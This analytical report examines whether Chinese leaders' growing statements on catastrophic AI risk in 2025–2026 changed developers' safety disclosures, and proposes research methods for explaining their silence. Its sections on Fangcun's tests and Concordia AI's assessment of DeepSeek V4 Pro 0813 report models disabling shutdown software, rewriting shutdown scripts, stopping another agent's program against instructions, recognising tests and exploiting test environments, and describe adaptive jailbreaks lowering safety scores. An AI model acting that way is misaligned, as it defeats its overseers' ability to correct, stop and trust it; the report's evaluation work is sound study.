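If developers can test for catastrophic risks but have other priorities, their government might change those priorities by showing concern. From April 2025 to November 2026, Chinese leaders, standards bodies and Party media discussed such risks more and more directly. For the first 15 months, the developers' documents hardly changed. Then, between August and November 2026, Z.ai warned that its new model was good at hacking, Moonshot and Tencent limited their models' hacking abilities, and an outside assessment commissioned by DeepSeek was published. Beijing's concern may have contributed to these changes, but over the same months the models also became much more capable and foreign pressure grew.

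### What officials said

None of the seven main signals requires a developer to run a dangerous-capability evaluation or publish the result.

| Date | Signal | On catastrophic risk | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | A general call for risk warnings and emergency response | Political guidance |
| September 2025 | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Loss of control and abuse of open models | Non-binding |
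| November 2025 | CAICT report | Loss of control is a medium-to-low priority | None |
| February 2026 | CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields | Voluntary tests |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | AI could slip out of control | Political guidance |
| September 2026 | TC260's Framework 3.0 | Updates a framework that already covered loss of control | Non-binding |
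| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | AI with goals of its own could threaten human survival | None |

At the April 2025 session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, Xi called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's later speech, that outsiders see only summaries of such sessions. A developer could easily read the April summary as a request for better content controls.

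Framework 2.0 was more specific. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, was quoted in the state-run China Daily calling the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". Wang also wrote that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, alongside national security and social stability. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from September 2024, as a "toolbox" and not hard law, and the second version didn't change that. TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, from around the same time, mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

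Two months later, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. The same issue of AI Safety in China covers a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report and warned that advanced AI could endanger "even human survival". At the end of 2025, a developer could therefore cite official bodies to justify either testing or postponing it.

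By contrast, CAICT added a category for frontier safety to its own benchmark in February 2026. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. According to AI Safety in China, the benchmark's first results dealt with AI agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse malicious tasks reliably. In March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who asked it to anticipate frontier risks. TC260's priorities for 2026 included agents, guardrails and chatbots that imitate people, but had no item specifically on weapons or loss of control.

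Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July included his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. Six months earlier he had raised the danger in a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that the leadership shares the worries of AI alignment researchers, because "controllability" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The state-led benchmark that Chen reported on four days before the conference opened covered data leaks and hallucinations. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected the speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

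By September the regulator was naming specific dangers. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on 10 September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, and the newsletter covered Framework 3.0 two weeks later. But *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put political and ideological security first in a September essay in the CAC's journal. Chen also wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

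The strongest language came last, on 16 November, when *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

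### Fifteen months with little change

Z.ai published its GLM-4 report before the Politburo session and its GLM-4.5 report after it. Neither report covers catastrophic risk, so the session made no visible difference to Z.ai's reporting.

DeepSeek's safety supplement to its *Nature* paper came out in the same month as Framework 2.0, but the journal's reviewers had prompted it. The technical report DeepSeek released with V4 had no safety section, although it came out seven months after Framework 2.0 and ten weeks after CAICT's new benchmark, which was enough time to add one.

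DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai didn't publish safety frameworks either. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found none at the three companies in its November 2025 index, and they still had none when the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 without safety results on 16 July, the day before the conference in Shanghai opened.

Yearly counts of disclosures would be better evidence than these examples, but China Economic Review reports only SemiAnalysis's combined figure for all years. That figure ends too early to include most of what developers did after Xi's speech, and it could be 3.6% even if disclosure had risen from 2% of releases in 2024 to 8% in 2026. The flagship documents show no sign of such a rise before August 2026.

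### Hacking comes first

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after Xi's speech. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. It had presented GLM-5's hacking score simply as a strength, but now described the ability as a reason for caution too.

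During the two weeks, vetted security partners helped evaluate the model. Such a delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before everyone has the model, but it doesn't reduce what the model can do afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A reader can't learn from the benchmark scores what the partners found or what Z.ai changed as a result.

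A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, first appeared on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha. Z.ai later confirmed that it had made the model and released the weights. Until then, nobody could have matched a published safety result to the model, however carefully Z.ai had tested it.

Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Tencent followed on 4 November with Hy4, an open model whose cybersecurity training data it limited to "defensive" content. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered out material on writing exploits, taking software apart to see how it works, and penetration testing, in which testers break into a system with its owner's permission. Tencent said it recognised the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost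 visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) describes the limits as a way to reduce misuse in both fields.

Filtering suits an open model better than training it to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals still has to find the filtered-out knowledge elsewhere. It also makes the model less useful to companies that defend networks, which use penetration testing and reverse engineering every day. Mistral had just advertised such skills. Tencent therefore seems to have given up some commercial value for safety, which a company is unlikely to do purely for show.

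Tencent still announced a safeguard rather than a test result. To judge whether the filter worked, a reader would need Hy4's hacking scores and those of a similar model trained without it. Reuters presents the limits at Moonshot and Tencent as part of an effort to prevent loss of control, but filtering out exploits mainly reduces misuse by people. It does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions. That is a practical concern for Hy4 because it can operate a computer (Dotson, 2026, *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*).

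### Fangcun's tests

Fangcun, the Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, did test for such behaviour in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. It examined whether the model would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. Fangcun ran the tests through the public API between 4 and 25 October 2026, and said that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing power or private access.

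The version Fangcun tested came out on 17 October and became the most-used model on OpenRouter within a week. According to AsiaOne, it did better than earlier V4 models on tests involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. Besides disabling shutdown software, it stopped another AI agent's program to free memory during a long task, although the testers had told it not to interfere with that program. Fangcun's researchers concluded that the model could prioritise finishing a job over caution when work had stalled.

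These results are weak evidence of DeepSeek's own attitude to disclosure, because Fangcun needed nothing from the company. But they show that a small Chinese group can publish critical results about a prominent Chinese model and name the model, which CAICT seldom does.

In passing, jacquesthibs also connects a post from Tencent's Hunyuan team with work by Fangcun and other groups. If Tencent invited these groups to test a model before release, it went further than DeepSeek did with V4.1 Flash. A company's post about outside work is weaker evidence than a full report, since it doesn't show who paid for the work or who decided what to publish.

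### DeepSeek commissions an assessment

On 26 November 2026, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, the fullest account so far of a DeepSeek model's dangerous capabilities. The assessment, which DeepSeek commissioned, covers five risk areas and measures how well the model's safeguards withstand deliberate attacks.

Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek couldn't review, revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome. The testers used the model only through an API and didn't examine its internal activity. They ran it with and without additional guardrails and compared it with four other models: its predecessor from April, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

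| Risk area | Main findings for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | It helps users find and exploit software flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | It beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | It knows a lot of chemistry, but isn't the strongest model tested on advanced reasoning or hazardous compounds |
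| Harmful manipulation | Its attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, but clearly less often than other models |
| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed models and the best open ones. But the best models keep getting more capable, so a model can trail them and still help a would-be attacker more than anything available a year earlier. In August, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI itself warns that lower capabilities don't necessarily make a model less risky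 to release.

The safeguards were the weaker part. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If both sets of figures share a baseline, guardrails can't have made up the whole loss in the worst area:

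65 − 47.3 ≈ 18 points

The unguarded results matter more for people who download the weights. Even those may understate the danger, because tests through an API don't cover a model that someone has retrained to stop refusing. OpenAI did test a version of gpt-oss retrained in this way.

The shutdown figure needs particular care because Concordia AI's records often showed signs that the model knew it was being tested in two well-known benchmarks, one of which measures resistance to shutdown. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, had written in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

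Such awareness could bias the result in either direction. If a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, then:

observed rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

Suppose the model recognised half the tests. If it behaved better in those and resisted shutdown in only 10% of them, it must have resisted in 70% of the others to average 40%. If it treated the tests it recognised as a game and resisted in 70% of them, it must have resisted in only 10% of the others. The 40% figure is therefore good evidence that the model can resist shutdown, but poor evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

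Concordia AI also audited the records for refusals, since a model that declines a hacking task looks less capable than it is. The audit found that the model sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Few of these attempts were exact shortcuts.

A tester that hopes for more commissions has some reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed and the client has no veto. Fangcun's results are a partial check on such leniency. Fangcun received no money from DeepSeek and tested a different model, but it also found that safety had improved over earlier versions and that a problem with shutdown remained.

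### Did official concern cause the change?

DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August, 105 days before the assessment came out, so early users could not have read its findings about the risks before downloading the model. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a page for people using the model through NVIDIA, still refers them to the original V4 technical report. DeepSeek improved its disclosure by paying someone else to write a separate document, but it did not change the report it gives its users.

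The *Qiushi* article came too late to explain why DeepSeek commissioned the assessment. It appeared ten days before the assessment came out, which was too little time to agree terms, test five models and write up the results. Xi's speech and Framework 3.0 are possible influences, but Concordia AI's account does not explain why DeepSeek wanted the assessment.

Official signals were also so frequent that almost any document would have followed one closely. From the Politburo session to the assessment there were 580 days. If one counts the 60 days after each signal, and the ten days left after the *Qiushi* article, they cover about:

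(6 × 60 + 10) / 580 = 64%

A document published on a random day would therefore have had nearly a two-in-three chance of appearing within two months of a signal. GLM-5.3's launch four weeks after Xi's speech would not be surprising even if the two were unrelated.

The subjects of the new disclosures are more informative than their dates. Xi, Framework 2.0 and *Qiushi* emphasised loss of control, but Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent acted mainly on hacking. That fits a response to what the models could do and to the alarm over Mythos better than a response to the leadership's words. DeepSeek's assessment fits the official concerns better because it also covers loss of control and biology. The comparison is less clear for Moonshot and Tencent, because Chen Yixin's essay made hacking an official concern in September, before their changes but after Z.ai's.

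Stronger models may also have caused both the signals and the disclosures. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues in the DigiChina collection that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. If developers reacted to the same progress, they might have made the August disclosures even without any speech from Xi.

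Beijing may have had more influence through export controls than through statements about risk. China was reported in July to be discussing limits, and by 29 October it had introduced new export controls on AI. Concordia AI's newsletter said these would not end open-weight releases. A company that weakened its model's hacking skills would find it easier to make its case to officials. Moonshot and Tencent made their changes in October and November, but neither is known to have given this as a reason.

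European law is another possible explanation in DeepSeek's case. The five areas in the assessment closely match the risks in the EU's Code of Practice, apart from radiological and nuclear weapons, and "systemic risk" is the EU's term. The Commission gained its enforcement powers 11 days before DeepSeek released the model. Concordia AI mentions that the European AI Office selected it for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators.

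But Concordia AI chose the tests, so their resemblance to the Code is better evidence about Concordia than about its client. Concordia's earlier work covered similar risks. According to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, it helped Shanghai AI Laboratory write a detailed frontier safety framework, and the laboratory's own tests include hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and self-replication. The assessment also appeared 15 weeks after the model's release, so it is unlikely to have been an attempt to comply with rules that expect a report by the time of release.

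DeepSeek had reasons to reassure Americans as well, and the assessment directly addresses Remler's complaint about missing biology tests. It came out a week after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, where, according to Trump, they agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Foreign customers could also use the assessment, especially the results on guardrails, which suggest how to deploy the model more safely.

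Chinese developers are less likely to have been following a stricter American example. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Those companies still published test results, so Chinese developers could have followed their example on disclosure.

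DeepSeek could also expect a fairly reassuring result. CAISI found that the original V4 did worse on some tests missing from DeepSeek's report, including one on hacking, than the report's own benchmarks suggested. A company whose model trails the leaders can commission a test of dangerous capabilities at little risk. If DeepSeek had already run private tests, it would also have known roughly what the testers would find. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art internal tests of such capabilities at less than one in five. If it ran no such tests, it knew less about the likely result and took a larger risk.

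DeepSeek had no veto, so it couldn't withhold unfavourable results once it had agreed to the terms, and the published findings included the 40% shutdown figure. A company interested only in good publicity would have wanted more control. Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3 wasn't reassuring either, although it concerned a skill that attracts customers. No Chinese developer has yet announced that its own model could seriously help someone make a pathogen.

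## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Most of the evidence about Chinese developers fits more than one explanation. When DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment, for example, it may have wanted to reassure foreign customers, American officials or the Chinese government. Researchers could learn more from evidence that fits some explanations but not others.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause of the silence. Cells with the same letter contain roughly the same prediction, so evidence on that point can't separate those explanations.

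| Explanation | Which firms should be most silent | On which risks | Should unpublished tests exist? | What would end the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-centred regulation | Firms that mainly serve the Chinese public | Catastrophic risks, far more than content (B) | For content, but hardly any for catastrophic risk (D) | A Chinese rule that requires the tests and their publication |
| Caution under US export controls | Firms that depend on foreign sales and American chips (A) | Weapons and hacking, when results are alarming | Yes, with bad results held back (E) | Looser controls, or a promise not to punish honest reports |
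| Commercial incentives | Firms that depend on selling models, often abroad (A) | Every risk that customers ignore, including content (C) | Yes, with bad results held back (E) | Customers, hosts or journals that ask for results |
| Different beliefs about risk | Firms whose leaders doubt the danger, whatever their size | Catastrophic risks, far more than content (B) | Hardly any for catastrophic risk (D) | A serious incident or a convincing demonstration |
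| Too few safety staff | Small start-ups | Every risk, including content (C) | Hardly any for catastrophic risk (D) | Money, recruits or outside testers |

It is especially hard to tell whether companies are silent because of content rules or because they doubt catastrophic risk, since both explanations predict silence on the same risks and the same lack of private tests. A serious incident would help separate them if Beijing didn't respond with a new rule. We would then expect companies that had doubted the risk to start testing for it, and companies that only follow the rules to carry on as before.

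Fear of sanctions and commercial incentives differ mainly over content, because only commercial incentives would lead a developer to leave out ordinary refusal rates.

The most useful evidence would show whether developers have run tests they didn't publish, since a report may lack results either because the developer never tested or because it withheld them. If many companies have privately tested for dangerous capabilities, then content rules, disbelief in the risks and thin staffing can't be the main causes. If almost none have, fear of sanctions and lost sales could be the main cause only if it discouraged companies from testing.

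### A worked example

Bayes' rule offers a way to combine several observations. Each explanation starts with a weight. Its likelihood is the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true:

new weight = (old weight × likelihood) / (sum of old weight × likelihood for all five)

Suppose exactly one explanation is the main cause and each starts with a weight of 20%. Two observations can then be used to update those weights. Start-ups published safety results for a larger share of their releases than large firms did, and Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, discloses more than most of its competitors. The likelihoods below are illustrative.

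| Explanation | Likelihood that start-ups disclose more | Likelihood that a listed firm discloses more than most | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-centred regulation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 24% |
| Caution under US export controls | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 14% |
| Commercial incentives | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 29% |
| Different beliefs about risk | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 24% |
| Too few safety staff | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 10% |

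If an explanation predicts nothing about company size, the start-ups' chance of coming out ahead is 0.5. The neutral figure for the listed firm is about 0.4, since a company picked at random has a four in nine chance of ranking among the top four of nine. The start-ups' figure falls to 0.2 under a staff shortage, which should affect small companies most. It is 0.6 under fear of export controls, because large firms have more foreign business to lose, and also 0.6 under commercial incentives, because little-known companies may gain more from reassuring customers.

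The products add up to 0.84, so the new weight for commercial incentives is 0.24 / 0.84, or 29%. That is a small lead, and it depends on one debatable number. The 0.2 for export controls assumes that a company already under sanctions would be especially careful. But such a company may also feel it has little left to lose. If so, 0.7 might be more reasonable:

0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
0.42 / 1.14 = 37%

Fear of export controls then rises from fourth place to first, and commercial incentives fall to 21%, even though the facts about Z.ai are the same in both calculations.

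The low weight for a staff shortage is more robust, because that explanation ranks last either way. But large firms may have a low disclosure rate mainly because they release so many variants. If accounting for this raised the likelihood of the start-up evidence under a staff shortage from 0.2 to 0.4, the explanation's weight in the original calculation would rise from 10% to 17%.

The calculation also treats the two observations as independent, although Z.ai is one of the five start-ups. Its published results contribute to the start-ups' lead, so multiplying the likelihoods counts some of the evidence twice.

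Overlapping causes are a more serious problem for the method. If each of the five causes can be present or absent, there are 31 combinations with at least one cause (2⁵ − 1), and the example considers only the five with a single cause. Suppose content rules determine which tests developers run, and commercial incentives determine which results they publish. This combination might predict both observations exactly as well as commercial incentives alone. The evidence would then leave the odds between these two explanations unchanged, even though they call for different remedies. The mix of causes may also differ between companies.

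It would help to know how much more developers would publish if one cause disappeared and the others stayed. To find out, researchers have to compare companies that face different pressures, or follow the same companies as the pressures change.

### Why companies with good results should speak up

Economists have long argued that a seller's silence is informative. Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* traces the argument to work by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom published between 1978 and 1981.

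In a simple example, five developers have models that would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, and customers pay more for safer models. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume each model scores the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. The average of the others is then 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That lowers the average to 20, and the developer with 30 follows. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the worst developer silent, and customers can infer that its score is low.

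Chinese developers stay silent about the safety of nearly all their releases, and those can't all be the worst. Economists who study other markets would find this less surprising. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed research on healthcare, education and finance, and found that unravelling, in which all but the worst sellers disclose their quality, often doesn't happen in practice. The known reasons it fails resemble the explanations for Chinese developers' silence.

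Asseyer and Weksler point out that the argument assumes all sellers know the quality of their goods. A developer that has run no tests has no score to publish, and its silence makes it easier for other developers to hide bad results, because customers can't tell why a given developer is silent. Content rules, disbelief and staff shortages could therefore help a company that stays silent out of fear or self-interest, even if they don't affect that company directly.

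Publishing may also take staff time or risk sanctions. Suppose that burden is equivalent to losing 25 points. The developers with 90 and 70 would still publish. The developer with 50 would stay silent, because publishing would gain it only 20 points over 30, the average of the three remaining developers. The two below it would stay silent too.

Customers may not be suspicious enough when a developer reports no safety results. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. A developer that has seen customers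 download millions of copies of a model without safety results has good reason to expect them to download the next one too.

Sellers also choose what to measure. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A careful buyer would ask which charts the salesman left at the office. Someone reading a technical report with 22 benchmark results and none on safety could likewise ask which results the developer left out.

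Even a company with good results may choose not to publish them. Hotz and Xiao showed that a firm may withhold information about its quality even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, and the resulting competition lowers profits. It is uncertain whether this applies to open models, but their developers already compete heavily on price.

A good reputation can have a similar effect. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, studied restaurants in Maricopa County, which introduced voluntary hygiene grades in 2011. Only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with poor results disclosed less often, but among those with an A, the cleanest also disclosed less often than the others. The researchers thought the best restaurants were probably staying silent to suggest that they had nothing to prove. Alibaba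 or Tencent might be silent for the same reason, though there is no evidence that their models are safer than the start-ups'.

### Testing the models without results

Bederson and colleagues could study the restaurants' motives because they had inspection results for restaurants that posted nothing. Researchers can get similar data for open-weight models by running the same safety tests on models with and without published results.

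If developers know their scores and hide the bad ones, models without published results should do worse than models with them. If developers never ran the tests, the gap should be smaller. But a developer that doesn't test may also do little safety training, so its models could score badly without the developer knowing. A large gap would therefore fit either explanation, which makes a small gap easier to interpret.

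The tests would also have to cover retrained models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have already retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. A developer might have tested only the original weights and honestly believed they were safe.

Another clue is whether companies leave out bad news more often than good news. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' frontier safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. Those accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the important changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

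Zhu considered two theories about organisations. In the first, specialised staff overlook changes outside their own area. This explains patchy reporting, but not why good news gets through more often. In the second, organisations show outsiders a reassuring version of what they do, which fits that imbalance better. Zhu still doesn't conclude that anyone hid the weaker commitments on purpose, since the people who write these accounts may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

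By the same reasoning, a Chinese developer that lacks the staff to write up results should leave good and bad ones unpublished about equally, while one that fears sanctions or lost sales should withhold mainly the bad ones. Researchers can't use Zhu's method on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, because these companies have no published frameworks to compare. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a company's full set of test results, including unreleased ones.

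### Comparing similar releases

A study could pair each Chinese release with a non-Chinese one of similar capability, openness, date and company size. Readers who didn't know the developers' names would record which safety results were published with each model, and for which risks. Chinese rules and American export controls would become more plausible as causes if Chinese developers disclosed less than their matches, while little difference would make causes shared by developers everywhere more likely.

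In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did some of the groundwork by searching the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face for safety-related words. The number of these words in a card depended much more on the model's developer than on its popularity. Google's and Meta's cards contained many, and Alibaba's Qwen cards contained few. DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss had both sparse and detailed cards.

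Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in safety documentation. This suggests that customer demand has little influence, although downloads are a poor measure of what paying customers want. Word counts are also a limited measure, because a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" and a laboratory trial could both add to them. Words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks appeared in the documentation of 256 models, but a matched study would have to record actual results.

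The main difficulty is finding enough matches. To detect a difference between disclosure rates of 4% and 20%, with the usual 80% chance of success, a simple comparison needs about 60 releases on each side:

7.84 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.16² ≈ 61

There may not be 60 comparable releases outside China. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes with Chinese models at the price and performance the market demands. Researchers could include weaker models to reach 60, but the developers of those models would have less reason to test for catastrophic risks. Counting each size of a model separately would raise the total without adding independent decisions about what to report.

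### Before and after a listing or a new rule

If the Commerce Department put another model developer on the Entity List, researchers could compare the change in its disclosures with the change at similar companies that stayed off the list:

effect of listing = change at the listed company − change at the others

If the listed company's disclosure rate fell from 4% to 2% while the rate at the other companies rose from 4% to 8%, the estimated effect would be −6 percentage points, even though the company's own rate fell by only two points. The comparison removes influences that affect all the companies equally, such as better models or a new test that everyone adopts.

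A company that expected the listing might change its behaviour beforehand. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has an annex on Zhipu (Z.ai) and the cyber forces of China's military, and a developer named in such an annex might immediately become more careful. The committee also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss important differences in how Chinese models behave. Developers may conclude that officials in Washington wouldn't believe a reassuring result, which would weaken one reason to publish.

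Other events would interfere too. Nanos and colleagues expect more American legislation and discuss China's response to the latest controls. If Beijing restricted exports of models in the same month as a listing, researchers couldn't tell which government caused a change in disclosure.

A new European duty could show whether developers publish more when a regulator demands evidence on catastrophic risk. Zhu's results are a reason not to expect too much. California's law has required companies to justify important changes to their safety frameworks since January 2026. Companies did not clearly identify 60% of such changes before then and 67% afterwards. Zhu had only three revisions from before the law and five from after it, so the increase doesn't show the law backfired.

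To test the effect of Europe's rules, researchers would have to compare Chinese models offered there with similar models that aren't. A developer might keep its riskiest model out of Europe, which would make the models offered there look better even if disclosure hadn't improved. Because the Code lets companies report privately, researchers should look for changes in testing as well as in publication.

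A binding Chinese rule on pathogens or loss of control would be the best test of the regulatory explanation. If the rule required testing but not publication, private tests should increase while public results stayed rare. Until there is such a rule, researchers could study a voluntary pledge. Zhang and colleagues report that the July 2025 update to the December 2024 safety pledge calls for closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Five companies that hadn't signed the original signed the update. Researchers could compare their disclosures before and after signing with those of companies that signed neither version, but companies that choose to sign may already have been planning to do more.

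### Asking laboratory staff in confidence

Staff know things that can't be learned from documents, such as whether anyone proposed a pathogen test and who decided against it. An interviewer should ask about specific events before motives: what the team tested before a particular release, who saw the results, and what happened to the draft safety section. People are more likely to remember whether a test took place than why they did something.

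Confidentiality would have to be strong. In the essay that Zhang translated, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu breaks off an optimistic passage about communism, writing "I'm worried this won't clear the censors". Someone who cuts short a hopeful remark in a personal essay is unlikely to tell a stranger about a hidden weapons result. At a company of 300 people, other details can also identify a speaker whose name is withheld.

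In such cases, survey researchers can give half the staff four harmless statements and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I know of a dangerous-capability test that my company didn't publish". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, the difference suggests that about 40% of staff know of such a test, and nobody has had to admit it individually. But with 100 people in each half and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points either way.

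Employees might not know of a test because a different department ran it. Interviewers should therefore speak to people in safety, product, legal and government relations teams, and ask for dated records where possible. Volunteers would probably include too many people with grievances, and managers might choose people who will repeat the company's position. Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date.

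Outside evaluators who work inside a company could avoid some of these problems. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, notes that public documents rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, and recommends that auditors see internal records and interview staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes arrangements in which evaluators share all their findings with the company, but what they publish ranges from nothing to a detailed report. Companies may be more willing to take part if little becomes public.

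Telling the explanations apart would require very little public disclosure. An evaluator could confirm whether a company had tested for each main risk before release, without giving the results. But companies with nothing embarrassing to hide would be the most likely to agree, so the answers might not represent the rest.

### Chinese and English documents

Developers sometimes describe the same model in English and Chinese, for example in an English technical report and a Chinese launch announcement. Bilingual readers could record every safety result in each. If fear of Washington were the main cause, results on hacking or weapons should be more common in the Chinese documents. If commercial incentives were the main cause, companies should advertise political compliance to Chinese customers and leave it out for foreigners. If disbelief or a lack of staff were the main cause, much the same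 results should be missing in both languages.

A difference between the Chinese and English versions of a report would be more informative than a match. American officials and analysts can read Chinese, so a company that seriously feared sanctions would omit an alarming result from both. But a paragraph missing from one version may only mean that nobody had time to translate it. Researchers would need to compare documents of the same type, because an announcement for customers leaves out much that engineers want to know. Since *anquan* can mean either safety or security, they should also record what the developer measured.

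### Private filings and public reports

Comparing what companies tell regulators with what they tell the public would show most directly whether they aren't testing for these risks or aren't publishing the results. If the filings contained many tests that never became public, the main gap would be in publishing. A regulator could help without releasing any company's scores by publishing only how many filings contained a test for each risk and how many of those tests were already public.

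The Chinese filings would be useful evidence about content risks but could be misleading about catastrophic ones. The assessment doesn't cover pathogens, so a developer with a private pathogen test would have no reason to include it. Researchers would have to ask for all the tests a company had run, well beyond what is in the filing. The authorities may also be unwilling to publish figures that show how much they know about dangerous models.

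European records would cover more of the relevant risks. Zhu notes that companies following the EU's Code have to send the AI Office each update to their safety framework within five business days. But the Office may have little information about Chinese developers that haven't signed the Code.

Even a large gap between a filing and a public report wouldn't show why the company left material out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. The paper is about models that companies use internally, but the same reasoning applies to a test that explains how to get weapons advice from a model. A company might withhold those instructions to protect the public. It would have less reason to withhold the fact that it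 ran the test, so researchers should look for that first.
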